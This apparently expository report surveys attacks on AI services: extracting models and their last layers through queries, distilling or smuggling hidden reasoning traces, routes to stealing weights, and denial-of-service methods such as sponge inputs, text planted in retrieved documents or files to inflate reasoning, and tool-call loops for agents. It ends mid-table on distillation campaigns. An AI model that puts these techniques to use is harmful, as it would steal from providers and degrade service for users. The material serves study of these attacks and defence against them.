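Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They extracted two logistic regressions from Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries, in 70 and 149 seconds. BigML's decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, don't reduce to equations, but the exact confidence value often identified the branch an input had followed, which let the researchers map the tree. The larger of the two trees took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum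 price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, the longest attack would have cost about $2.

A model's owner can make theft harder by returning only the label, such as "approve" or "reject". A label shows only which side of the boundary an input falls on, so the thief has to search for the boundary by moving inputs back and forth across it. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model this way, with over 99% agreement, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries.

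### Recovering one layer of a large language model

A language model has billions of weights arranged in many layers, and nobody has published a way to solve for all of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer by exploiting a weakness in the shape of the model.

Just before a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), it computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to produce one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores, so the scores cannot all vary independently. In the smallest version of LLaMA, an openly available model, 4,096 hidden numbers produce 32,000 scores.

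A toy model with a four-word vocabulary and a hidden vector of length 2 shows the effect. Each word has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first number in the hidden vector, plus the second weight times the second number.

| Word | Its weights | Scores when hidden vector is (1, 2) | Scores when it is (3, 1) | Scores when it is (5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
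| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. Each score in the last column is twice the one in the first score column plus the one in the second, so the third query added no new information. However many queries the attacker sends, every column will be a combination of the first two. The number of columns needed to produce all the others is called the rank. Here the rank is two, which equals the length of the hidden vector that the attacker wanted to know.

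From the same columns, the attacker can also recover the last layer's weight matrix, but only multiplied by another, unknown matrix. For example, doubling every weight and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker who sees only the scores cannot distinguish the two versions.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models whose sizes they could check. Its estimate was exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and they then found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

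Commercial services don't return the full list of scores. But in early 2024, OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely words and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen words. Combining these features let the researchers work out the rest of the list a few words at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
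| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, and both companies then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

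The attack recovers only a model's last layer, which is of no use without the rest. In the smallest LLaMA model, that layer holds about 131 million of 7 billion weights, or 2%. An attacker can use it to estimate roughly how large the model is, which developers often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath, because the calculations there are not linear. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory of stealing whole language models, but for a much simpler family that includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

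### Learning from another model's answers

A thief can avoid the algebra by using distillation, which means sending questions to the original model, called the teacher, and training a second model, called the student, to give the same answers.

Copying a model from its answers works better when each answer contains more information. If a classifier only labels a photograph "husky", the student model trained on its answers learns one fact. If the classifier gives 70% for husky, 29% for malamute and almost nothing for teapot, the student also learns which animals look alike, and needs fewer photographs to draw the boundary between them.

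Reasoning traces, the working that a language model writes before its final answer, give a student model far more information than the answer alone. The answer to a physics problem may be a single number, which many wrong methods could also produce by luck. The working shows which method the teacher model used, where it checked its work and what it did after a mistake. It also gives the student much more text to imitate. On 10,000 questions from mathematics, science and programming, the traces of the open model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens.

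Most leading developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much this protects models from being copied. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher because its full reasoning is public, and trained the same student, a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, on different parts of the teacher's output. The MATH500 benchmark consists of competition mathematics, and JEEBench consists of harder problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

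| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Answers and reconstructed reasoning | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| Answers and real reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| (DeepSeek-R1 itself) | 91.6% | 87.1% |

Training on the answers alone made the student worse, probably because it learned to skip its own working. Training on real reasoning closed about a quarter of the gap between student and teacher on JEEBench and very little of it on MATH500. A student this small, trained on 10,000 examples, falls far short of the teacher, but a thief with more resources would do better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the number of teacher outputs and the computing power available for training among the factors that determine the student's ability.

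The study's main contribution is the "reconstructed reasoning". Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write plausible working for a given question, answer and summary, then used its output in place of the teacher's hidden reasoning. The reconstruction need not match the original, as long as the student learns from it. In the table, it helped the student about half as much as the original reasoning did on JEEBench.

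Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent theft. They tested this on a commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, collecting 10,000 answers for $173, but the results are less convincing than the conclusion. When the model that filled in the hidden reasoning had learned from a weak open model, the Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench, only three points better than with no training, and got slightly worse at programming. When it had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the student scored 43.7%, exactly what it had achieved with DeepSeek-R1's own freely available reasoning. Stealing from GPT-5.4 mini added nothing on that test and about four points on MATH500. The researchers expect the method to be useful when the target is much stronger than any open model, which is the case developers worry about most, but the experiment did not test this.

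Developers have run their own comparisons with stronger models. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. OpenAI published a similar experiment in November 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained two copies of one student on a recent OpenAI model's programming and defensive security work, one using summaries and the other full reasoning, followed by a little further training with rewards for correct answers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the student trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, against 26.2% for the other, and 38.4% against 30.6% on SEC-bench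 Pro, another security test.

Those results allowed each student about 520,000 tokens of reasoning. With only 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, at 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full reasoning. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens. Still, OpenAI reasonably concludes that full reasoning transfers skills beyond the teacher's tasks, since those were defensive and ExploitBench tests attack. A student can pick up such skills without the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests.

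Both companies have a commercial interest in keeping their reasoning hidden, but Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The comparisons also show how much a student model can still learn from summaries. A student that scores 71.8% after training on summaries is a capable programmer, but how much of that ability came from the teacher depends on the student's score before training.

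### Hidden reasoning that moved between models

Providers generally don't store a model's hidden reasoning between messages. They encrypt it and send it to the customer's program, which can't read it but returns it with the next message so that the model can carry on. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they could recover hidden reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by passing the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company. The providers then blocked the method.

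OpenAI's block was incomplete. That same month, researchers at the security company Xint found another way to move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another. Their method, described in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026), used a feature for compressing long conversations, which OpenAI's new protections did not cover. The researchers obtained reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's strongest models at the time, through two much older models. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on October 23, without describing it publicly.

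Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, notes that Xint did not report training a model on what it extracted. The demonstration therefore shows that reasoning leaked, while the evidence that leaked reasoning is valuable comes from the distillation experiments. The case also resembles that of the Go programs that learned to resist one attack and lost to a variation on it, since OpenAI knew that reasoning could move between models but closed only the route it had been shown.

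OpenAI's later changes are broader. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if anyone edits an earlier message. Older, less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. In OpenAI's internal tests, other models played the attacker and adapted their approach. Their attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had those odds, a thief who wanted 10,000 traces would need about 5 million attempts instead of 18,500, which would be hard to hide. Like any such test, this one covers only attacks that somebody has thought of.

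### Taking the weights

A thief who copies the weights needs none of these methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard reference on how weights could be stolen, and it identifies 38 distinct ways to steal them. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups these into nine categories, which include running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, misusing existing credentials, gaining physical access, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting an employee.

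The report also defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, or attacking many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

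These levels are useful because they specify which attackers a developer is secure against. A developer at level 2 may be safe from the criminals who attack most companies but have almost no chance against a foreign intelligence service. However, the levels are based on estimates rather than experiments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive was a co-author of the research, reports that the researchers estimated how feasible each route would be for each kind of attacker. Nobody has tested the levels by having such attackers try.

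In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 routes by which these could be stolen and sets out another five security levels. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it could be passed on in a short conversation. According to RAND, the lower levels require little more than good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow.

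### How long two terabytes take to leave

Weights have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out over a network is

number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 ÷ bits per second

| Outgoing rate | Time for two terabytes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
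| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

At the highest speeds in the table, a thief could copy the weights out before anyone has read the first alarm. At 10 megabits per second, the thief has to stay undetected for nearly three weeks. Limiting the rate of outgoing data therefore helps however the thief got in, even if nobody foresaw the route.

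Limiting how much data can leave the servers is practical because a language model's normal output is small. A token is about four bytes of text, so a machine that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out about 32 kilobits per second. If the operator capped that machine at three times this rate, two terabytes of weights would take over five years to leave through it. The margin is smaller for a whole service. At a million tokens a second, normal traffic reaches two terabytes in less than six days, and a thief who kept to 1% of that traffic to avoid attention would need about 19 months. It therefore makes sense to limit each machine as well as the total, and to let the machines that hold the weights send data to very few destinations.

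The thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 makes the file four times smaller and cuts 19 days to less than five, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. The limit has to apply to every connection, including the ones engineers use to move models between data centres. It also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a copy, since two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

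It also does not help against distillation. Ten thousand full reasoning traces of the length Zhang and colleagues measured total about 245 megabytes, roughly one eight-thousandth of the size of the weights, and they leave the system as ordinary responses to customers.

### What defences cost honest users

Any defence against copying through queries has to make the answers less useful to a thief, and honest customers receive the same answers.

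Hiding scores is the oldest approach. It does little harm to a chat service, where most people never see a probability, but more to a medical or credit model, whose users need to know when an answer is doubtful. It also hinders outside researchers, who can forecast rare harmful answers much more easily with access to the model's probabilities. The protection is incomplete, because Carlini and colleagues could still recover hidden scores as long as they could adjust them, using about 15 times as many queries per score. They point out that the option to adjust words' scores also has legitimate uses, such as forcing a model's output into a fixed format. Replacing that option with a list of forbidden words would stop their attack and keep some of those uses.

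Hiding a model's reasoning hurts users more. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and rely on them to see what an agent is doing. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs for longer. The objection is serious because it means a defence against theft can make breakdowns harder to notice. Summaries of the reasoning partly answer it if they mention the step that went wrong.

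The newer protections also affect developers who edit a conversation's history, for instance to shorten it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model then loses its earlier reasoning and has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and may produce a worse answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its measures cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A customer who sends a million requests a month could still have several hundred blocked by mistake, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. The company also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

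Only a very tight rate limit would stop an attacker who is willing to wait. Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 queries, spread over 100 accounts and ten days, come to ten a day from each account, fewer than many ordinary users send. To detect the pattern, the provider has to compare queries across accounts, which Carlini and colleagues warn is a risk to privacy. Reducing the total number of queries can still weaken the copy, however. Zhang and colleagues' student model scored 80.8% on MATH500 when trained on 15,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, but 67.0% when trained on 5,000, which was below its score before any training.

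A provider can instead alter its outputs so that a student model learns poorly from them. Adding noise to the scores is a crude way to do this and makes the model less useful to everyone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a gentler method, in which a language model rewrites the reasoning before the user sees it. This strongly hindered distillation, and the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. However, a customer who reads the reasoning to check an agent's work now sees an altered version. A thief can also discard the rewritten reasoning and use Zhang and colleagues' method, which needs only the answers, and the provider has to keep those correct for honest customers.

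Watermarks are the defense against copying that affects users least. The provider builds a faint statistical pattern into its text, and a student model trained on enough of that text reproduces the pattern, which the provider can then test for. The rewriting study detected its watermarks with essentially no false alarms. A stronger pattern is easier to detect but tends to lower the quality of the text. Watermarks don't prevent copying, so they are useful mainly to a provider that can sue the copier or cut off its access. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a watermark would survive if the thief replaced the reasoning with a reconstruction and trained on that instead.

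## Experiments on denial of service

Someone who can neither copy a model nor change its answers may still be able to stop other people from using it. Website operators guard against floods of requests by limiting how many each visitor can send. This protects an AI service less, because the amount of computation a request needs depends on its content, and a short message can require a very long computation.

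### Why a short request can be expensive

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and every token takes another pass through the network. The answer ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit that the operator has set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

cost per token × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

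A 20-token question with a 200-token answer uses 220 tokens. If another question of the same length leads the model to generate 19,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of similar length, the total is 19,220 tokens, about 87 times as many.

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares latency attacks on deep learning models to older attacks on ordinary software, in which a short text makes a search routine run for an extremely long time. Filters that count requests or measure their size don't catch such inputs. The final answer may also be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy won't detect the attack.

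Many techniques that make models more efficient also add to the risk of denial of service. Some networks, for example, stop early on easy inputs, and others use only part of their weights for each token. These techniques reduce the average computation per request, but the maximum remains much higher than the average, and attackers look for inputs that come close to that maximum.

### Sponge examples

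In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure how much an attacker can increase the time and energy a model needs to process an input without making the input longer. They found such inputs by trial and error and compared them with ordinary text of the same length. The worst inputs made an English–German translator take 26 times as long and use 31 times as much energy. An English–French translator took about four times as long, and some quick classification tasks hardly slowed down.

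Part of the effect comes from how software splits text into tokens. It keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar ones into fragments, so a single typing error can raise a rare word from four tokens to seven. The search also found inputs that led to very long translations, and the two effects multiply. Image classifiers perform nearly the same calculation for every picture of a given size. The attack raised their energy use by only 1–3%, and only on a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping zeros.

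Shumailov and colleagues made Microsoft's Azure translation service take up to six seconds on a 50-character text, instead of about a millisecond. The increase is 6,000-fold largely because the baseline is so short, but six seconds is still a long time for one line of text. They sent one text at a time, used about 200,000 queries and assumed no rate limit. They did not measure whether other customers had to wait. Gu and colleagues mention a later, failed attempt to reproduce the original sponge results.

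Image systems are more vulnerable if their workload depends on what is in the picture. Software that tracks objects on a road compares each new detection with the objects it is already following, so an attacker who creates phantom objects adds work. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called SlowTrack that slowed the tracking stage of a driving system 454-fold but the whole camera system only 28-fold. If the attacked stage normally takes up a share f of the running time and becomes A times slower, the whole system becomes

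1 + f × (A − 1)

times slower. The two SlowTrack figures fit a tracking stage that normally takes about 6% of the time. If a stage took 5% of the time, and the deadline were twice the normal running time, an attacker would have to slow that stage more than 21-fold before the system missed a deadline. SlowTrack went far beyond that. In a driving simulator it caused crashes about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

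### Making a model reason for longer

An attacker can make reasoning models waste much more computation than other models. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted text in documents that an application looks up for its users. The text gave the model extra work to do before it answered. This work took place in the hidden reasoning, so the user saw a normal answer. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for factual questions, with the increase in brackets.

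| Model | Long web articles: normal | Under attack | Short passages: normal | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 160 | 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 (13×) | 160 | 6,120 (39×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 150 | 2,940 (20×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 (6×) | 220 | 4,450 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 340 | 1,710 (5×) | 140 | 2,870 (20×) |

The largest relative increases in token use occurred mostly because the questions normally need little reasoning. Under attack, o1 used between 7,100 and 7,800 tokens on every set of questions in the study. That was 46 times its normal amount on the short passages but only six times on murder mysteries, which already took a lot of reasoning. Accuracy on the factual questions usually changed by a few percentage points, so users would have had little reason to complain.

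Newer models have not become more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Kumar and colleagues planted text in files that coding agents read, reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, about 4 in Codex and 10 to 13 in OpenCode. All the finished programs passed their tests.

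An attacker can also directly send requests that take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that make other models reason at great length. Across ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the responses averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. Filters designed to detect such prompts missed more than 98% of them.

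Liu and colleagues then simulated a service that capped responses at about 32,000 tokens. Hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, roughly halving what was left for everyone else. Each hostile request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, well above the six- or sevenfold difference in tokens. The gap could be due to lighter ordinary traffic or to long responses needing more computing time per token, but either way the result depends heavily on what the other users are doing.

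These attacks also do not always work outside the setting they were built for. ReasoningBomb lengthened o1's reasoning by less than a fifth when Kumar and colleagues compared it with their own method. However, they had an interest in it performing poorly, and Liu and colleagues had designed ReasoningBomb's prompts for direct use.

Models can also overthink without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models received questions that lacked an essential fact and kept repeating their reasoning instead of declining to answer.

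### Drawing agents into repeated tool calls

A cap on response length gives less protection when an agent produces many responses during one task. With a cap of 16,384 tokens per response, six responses can still total 98,304 tokens.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested six models with that cap in place. They altered tools so that an agent had to make several long calls before getting the result it needed. The models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per task. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large went from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase, and the smallest increase was 66-fold. Depending on the model and the tasks, the attack worked and the agent still got the right result 76–96% of the time.

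During the attack, other users of the same machine lost about half their throughput. The key-value cache, the part of the chip's memory where a language model stores intermediate results for every unfinished response, went from less than 1% full to between 35% and 74% full. An attack that lengthened only one response had little effect on other users in the same test. The experiment used a simulator with 25 tasks running at once, and Zhou and colleagues warn that agents in real use may behave differently.

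Reviewing each part of an agent separately may not reveal the problem. *OverServe* (2026) describes tools and prompts that pass review individually but, when paired, keep a business agent working long after it should have stopped. An attacker may not need to alter a tool's output. One attack in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) consists only of false time-out errors, up to four per task, which lead the agent to repeat its work. Genuine time-outs on an overloaded service could have the same effect and make the overload worse. It is unclear how common any of this would be in practice because, as *Clawdrain* (2026) points out, there is little evidence from deployed agents about attacks of this kind through third-party plugins.

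### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add to a model's training data may not need access to the running service. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which customers can train further on their own examples. A single poisoned example, at a cost of less than a dollar, was enough to make outputs repetitive and lengthen them from about 500 tokens to the maximum of about 16,000. The maximum still applied, which limited the increase to about 32-fold. This kind of training changes only the customer's own version of the model, so the likely victim is a company that trains on data it hasn't checked.

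Poisoning can also trap agents in loops. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes shopping agents that kept clicking a button that did nothing.

In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) used poisoning to make a model consume more energy on every input, almost cancelling the energy savings from efficient chips. The attacker needs to control only a few training updates, which is realistic when a company outsources training. Cinà and colleagues found that cleaning the model afterwards may cost too much for most users. A cheaper remedy is to remove unnecessary weights. According to Gu and colleagues, this cut the energy overhead from about 4× to 1.3×, with some loss of accuracy.

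### Provoking refusals

A service can also become unavailable because its safety measures block legitimate users. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safety filter classify ordinary requests as dangerous. The attacker either inserts hidden text into the victim's software or poisons the data used to train the filter. The experiments ran on local computers rather than live services, and a user who inspects the software's settings can find and remove the hidden text. An attacker who has to tamper with each victim's software will also struggle to block many people at once.

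Robots are easier to reach, because anyone nearby can speak to them or put something in front of their cameras. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few spoken words triggered a robot's protective stop up to 98.3% of the time. In another, a single altered image made robot-control models ignore later instructions in 76.2% of cases on average. Limits on computing time don't help against these attacks, since neither needs to increase computation.

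The same weakness affects systems that reject unfamiliar inputs or refer them to a person. Someone who sends a steady stream of such inputs can keep the system refusing, or keep its human reviewers too busy to deal with real cases.

### How a few long requests delay everyone

On a server that handles one request at a time, a long request holds up everyone behind it. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before a request starts follows from a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

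mean wait = arrival rate × mean squared service time / (2 × (1 − load))

The load is the share of time the server is busy, which equals the arrival rate times the mean service time. Suppose 0.5 requests arrive per second and each takes one second. The load is 0.5 and the mean squared service time is 1, so the wait is 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5), or 0.5 seconds.

If 1% of the requests take 40 seconds, the mean service time becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 40, or 1.39 seconds, and the load rises to 0.695. The mean squared service time becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,600, or 16.99. The wait becomes 0.5 × 16.99 / (2 × 0.305), or about 14 seconds.

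The server is 39% busier, but people wait 28 times as long. Most of the delay arises because some requests take much longer than others. If every request took 1.39 seconds, the load would be the same but the wait would be only 1.6 seconds.

| Share of requests that take 40 seconds | Load | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0.5 seconds |
| 1% | 69.5% | 14 seconds |
| 2% | 89% | 75 seconds |
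| 3% | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, an attack slightly more than doubled the demand on a cloud service that was already near capacity. The 99th-percentile waiting time for legitimate requests rose between 2.3-fold and 12.8-fold, depending on how the requests arrived.

### Why large providers may be harder to slow down

Unlike the server in this example, large language-model services process many requests at once and admit a new one as soon as another finishes, which engineers call continuous batching. If a server has 16 places, a very long request takes up one of them, and other requests can still use the remaining 15.

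Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested a server of this kind running a model of 8 billion weights on one graphics card. Even when 50–75% of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for their first token. Wang and colleagues concluded that attacks that merely lengthen answers are largely ineffective against modern services. Their main comparison, also on a single card, fits this conclusion less well. There the same attack raised the average wait from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds, and another existing attack raised it from 0.13 to 10.6 seconds on a different model.

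The likely explanation is that the server runs out of memory. While the key-value cache has room, a long answer hardly affects other users. Once the cache is full, the server has to stop admitting requests, or remove half-finished ones and redo part of the work later. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the cache full, which raised the average wait on one model from 0.13 seconds to 98 seconds. The attacker's requests would have cost less than a dollar. Running the model on four cards instead of two greatly reduced the effect, and an attack of the same strength failed on eight cards.

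Many of the experiments used small open models on one machine, or assumed that nobody limits the number of requests. A provider with thousands of chips has far more memory to fill, so an attacker would need a much larger stream of requests, which is easier to notice. The slowdown factors from these experiments are therefore good evidence of how much extra work one request can cause, but poor estimates of how much a large service would slow down. They are better estimates for a company that runs its own model on one or two cards. Large services are less protected when they are already busy. In tests based on real traffic records, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary demand at busy times reduced the cost of their attack by about 40%.

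### Attacks on the bill

Spare capacity keeps a service fast, but it costs money. If an operator automatically adds machines whenever demand rises, users may notice nothing while the owner's bill becomes unaffordable.

If the Mistral Large agent that went from 87 tokens to 57,255 were billed at $10 per million output tokens, the price that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, each task would cost 57 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent. At 10,000 such tasks a day, the daily bill would rise from about $9 to about $5,700. The real bill would be higher because the agent also reprocesses the growing conversation at every call.

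An attacker who pays by the token bears much of this cost. Liu and colleagues point out that with a flat subscription or a free account, nearly all of it falls on the provider. If the attacker plants the text in a web page, the owner of the application that reads it pays, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the service. The owner may also find it hard to work out what went wrong, because the extra tokens are in the hidden reasoning. A fixed spending limit caps the owner's losses, but the application stops working once the budget runs out.

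### Limits and the legitimate work they refuse

Detecting hostile requests would be the ideal defence, but it has worked badly so far. Kumar and colleagues tried three products that screen inputs for attacks, and none flagged the planted text. They also had another model filter the retrieved documents. When the attacker had mixed the extra work into the relevant facts, filtering removed the extra reasoning but cut answer accuracy from 60% to 30%.

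A hard limit works without having to distinguish hostile requests from honest ones. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the resources that normal inputs use before a model is released, then stopping any request that uses far more. In the queueing example with 1% of requests at 40 seconds, stopping every request after 10 seconds would cut the average wait from 14 seconds to 1.1. It would also stop every honest request that needs more than 10 seconds, and those may well be the hard questions people use a reasoning model for.

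How much a limit harms normal use depends on whether the task has a natural maximum. A translation is seldom much longer than the original, so a tight limit does little harm. Yet Gu and colleagues cite a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical output. Reasoning has no natural maximum length, and although the number of objects in a road scene has a maximum in principle, too tight a limit can be dangerous. One cap on the number of objects passed to a tracker removed nearly all of an attack's slowdown, but let through only 42% of genuine detections.

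Some developers instead try to make models reason less. In one study, an instruction to be concise shortened responses by about 48%, but a model can ignore the instruction and an attacker can contradict it. Early stopping ends the reasoning once the model seems confident enough or more work seems unlikely to help. This harms performance on hard questions less than a fixed cap does, but the guarantee is only statistical and may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the stopping rule.

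Per-user budgets stop one account from taking all the capacity, but an attacker can open many accounts. In the cloud experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, the operator therefore set a shared limit on everyone who had not logged in. During a flood from fake accounts, this limit cut the 99th percentile of legitimate users' waiting times from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also raised the share of legitimate requests refused among users who had not logged in from 2.8% to 52.1%, so most of those users would have experienced the defence as an outage.

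With separate queues, an operator refuses less work. In the queueing example, moving the 40-second requests to a second server would return everyone else's wait to about 0.5 seconds, and the long requests would wait five seconds on average. But the second server would be idle 80% of the time, and the operator would have to predict which requests will be long, which is difficult when attackers write prompts that look ordinary. Wang and colleagues add that strict sharing between users can make people with long documents wait a very long time.

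For agents, the limit has to cover the whole task. Zhou and colleagues capped the total number of tokens and tool calls. This limited resource use, but the attack adapted and used as much of the allowance as it could. An attacker can also stay within the limit on every component and still overload the system. The operator therefore needs a running total across all the models and tools used for a task, with a maximum high enough for the longest legitimate one.

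## Records of many deployed systems

Companies, governments and volunteers keep records of copied models, stolen access, outages, failing chips and harm to the public. An event appears in these records only if somebody noticed it, decided that it counted and was willing to report it. The totals therefore depend on how people collect reports as well as on how often systems fail.

### Copying campaigns

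In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

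American developers don't sell to customers in China, so the companies allegedly got access through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route closed, their software switched automatically to another.

The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI is unusually specific, because it lists which American models each company copied. According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied from 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. That period and the list can't both be right, because two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have kept copying after mid-2025 to train later versions of V3.

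The agencies recommend three measures. Developers should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. They should share what they find with cloud companies and resellers, since no single provider sees a whole campaign. They should also subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is less useful. This last measure could harm honest customers, because those wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without an error message.

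The most detailed published counts are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column converts each one to a daily rate.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
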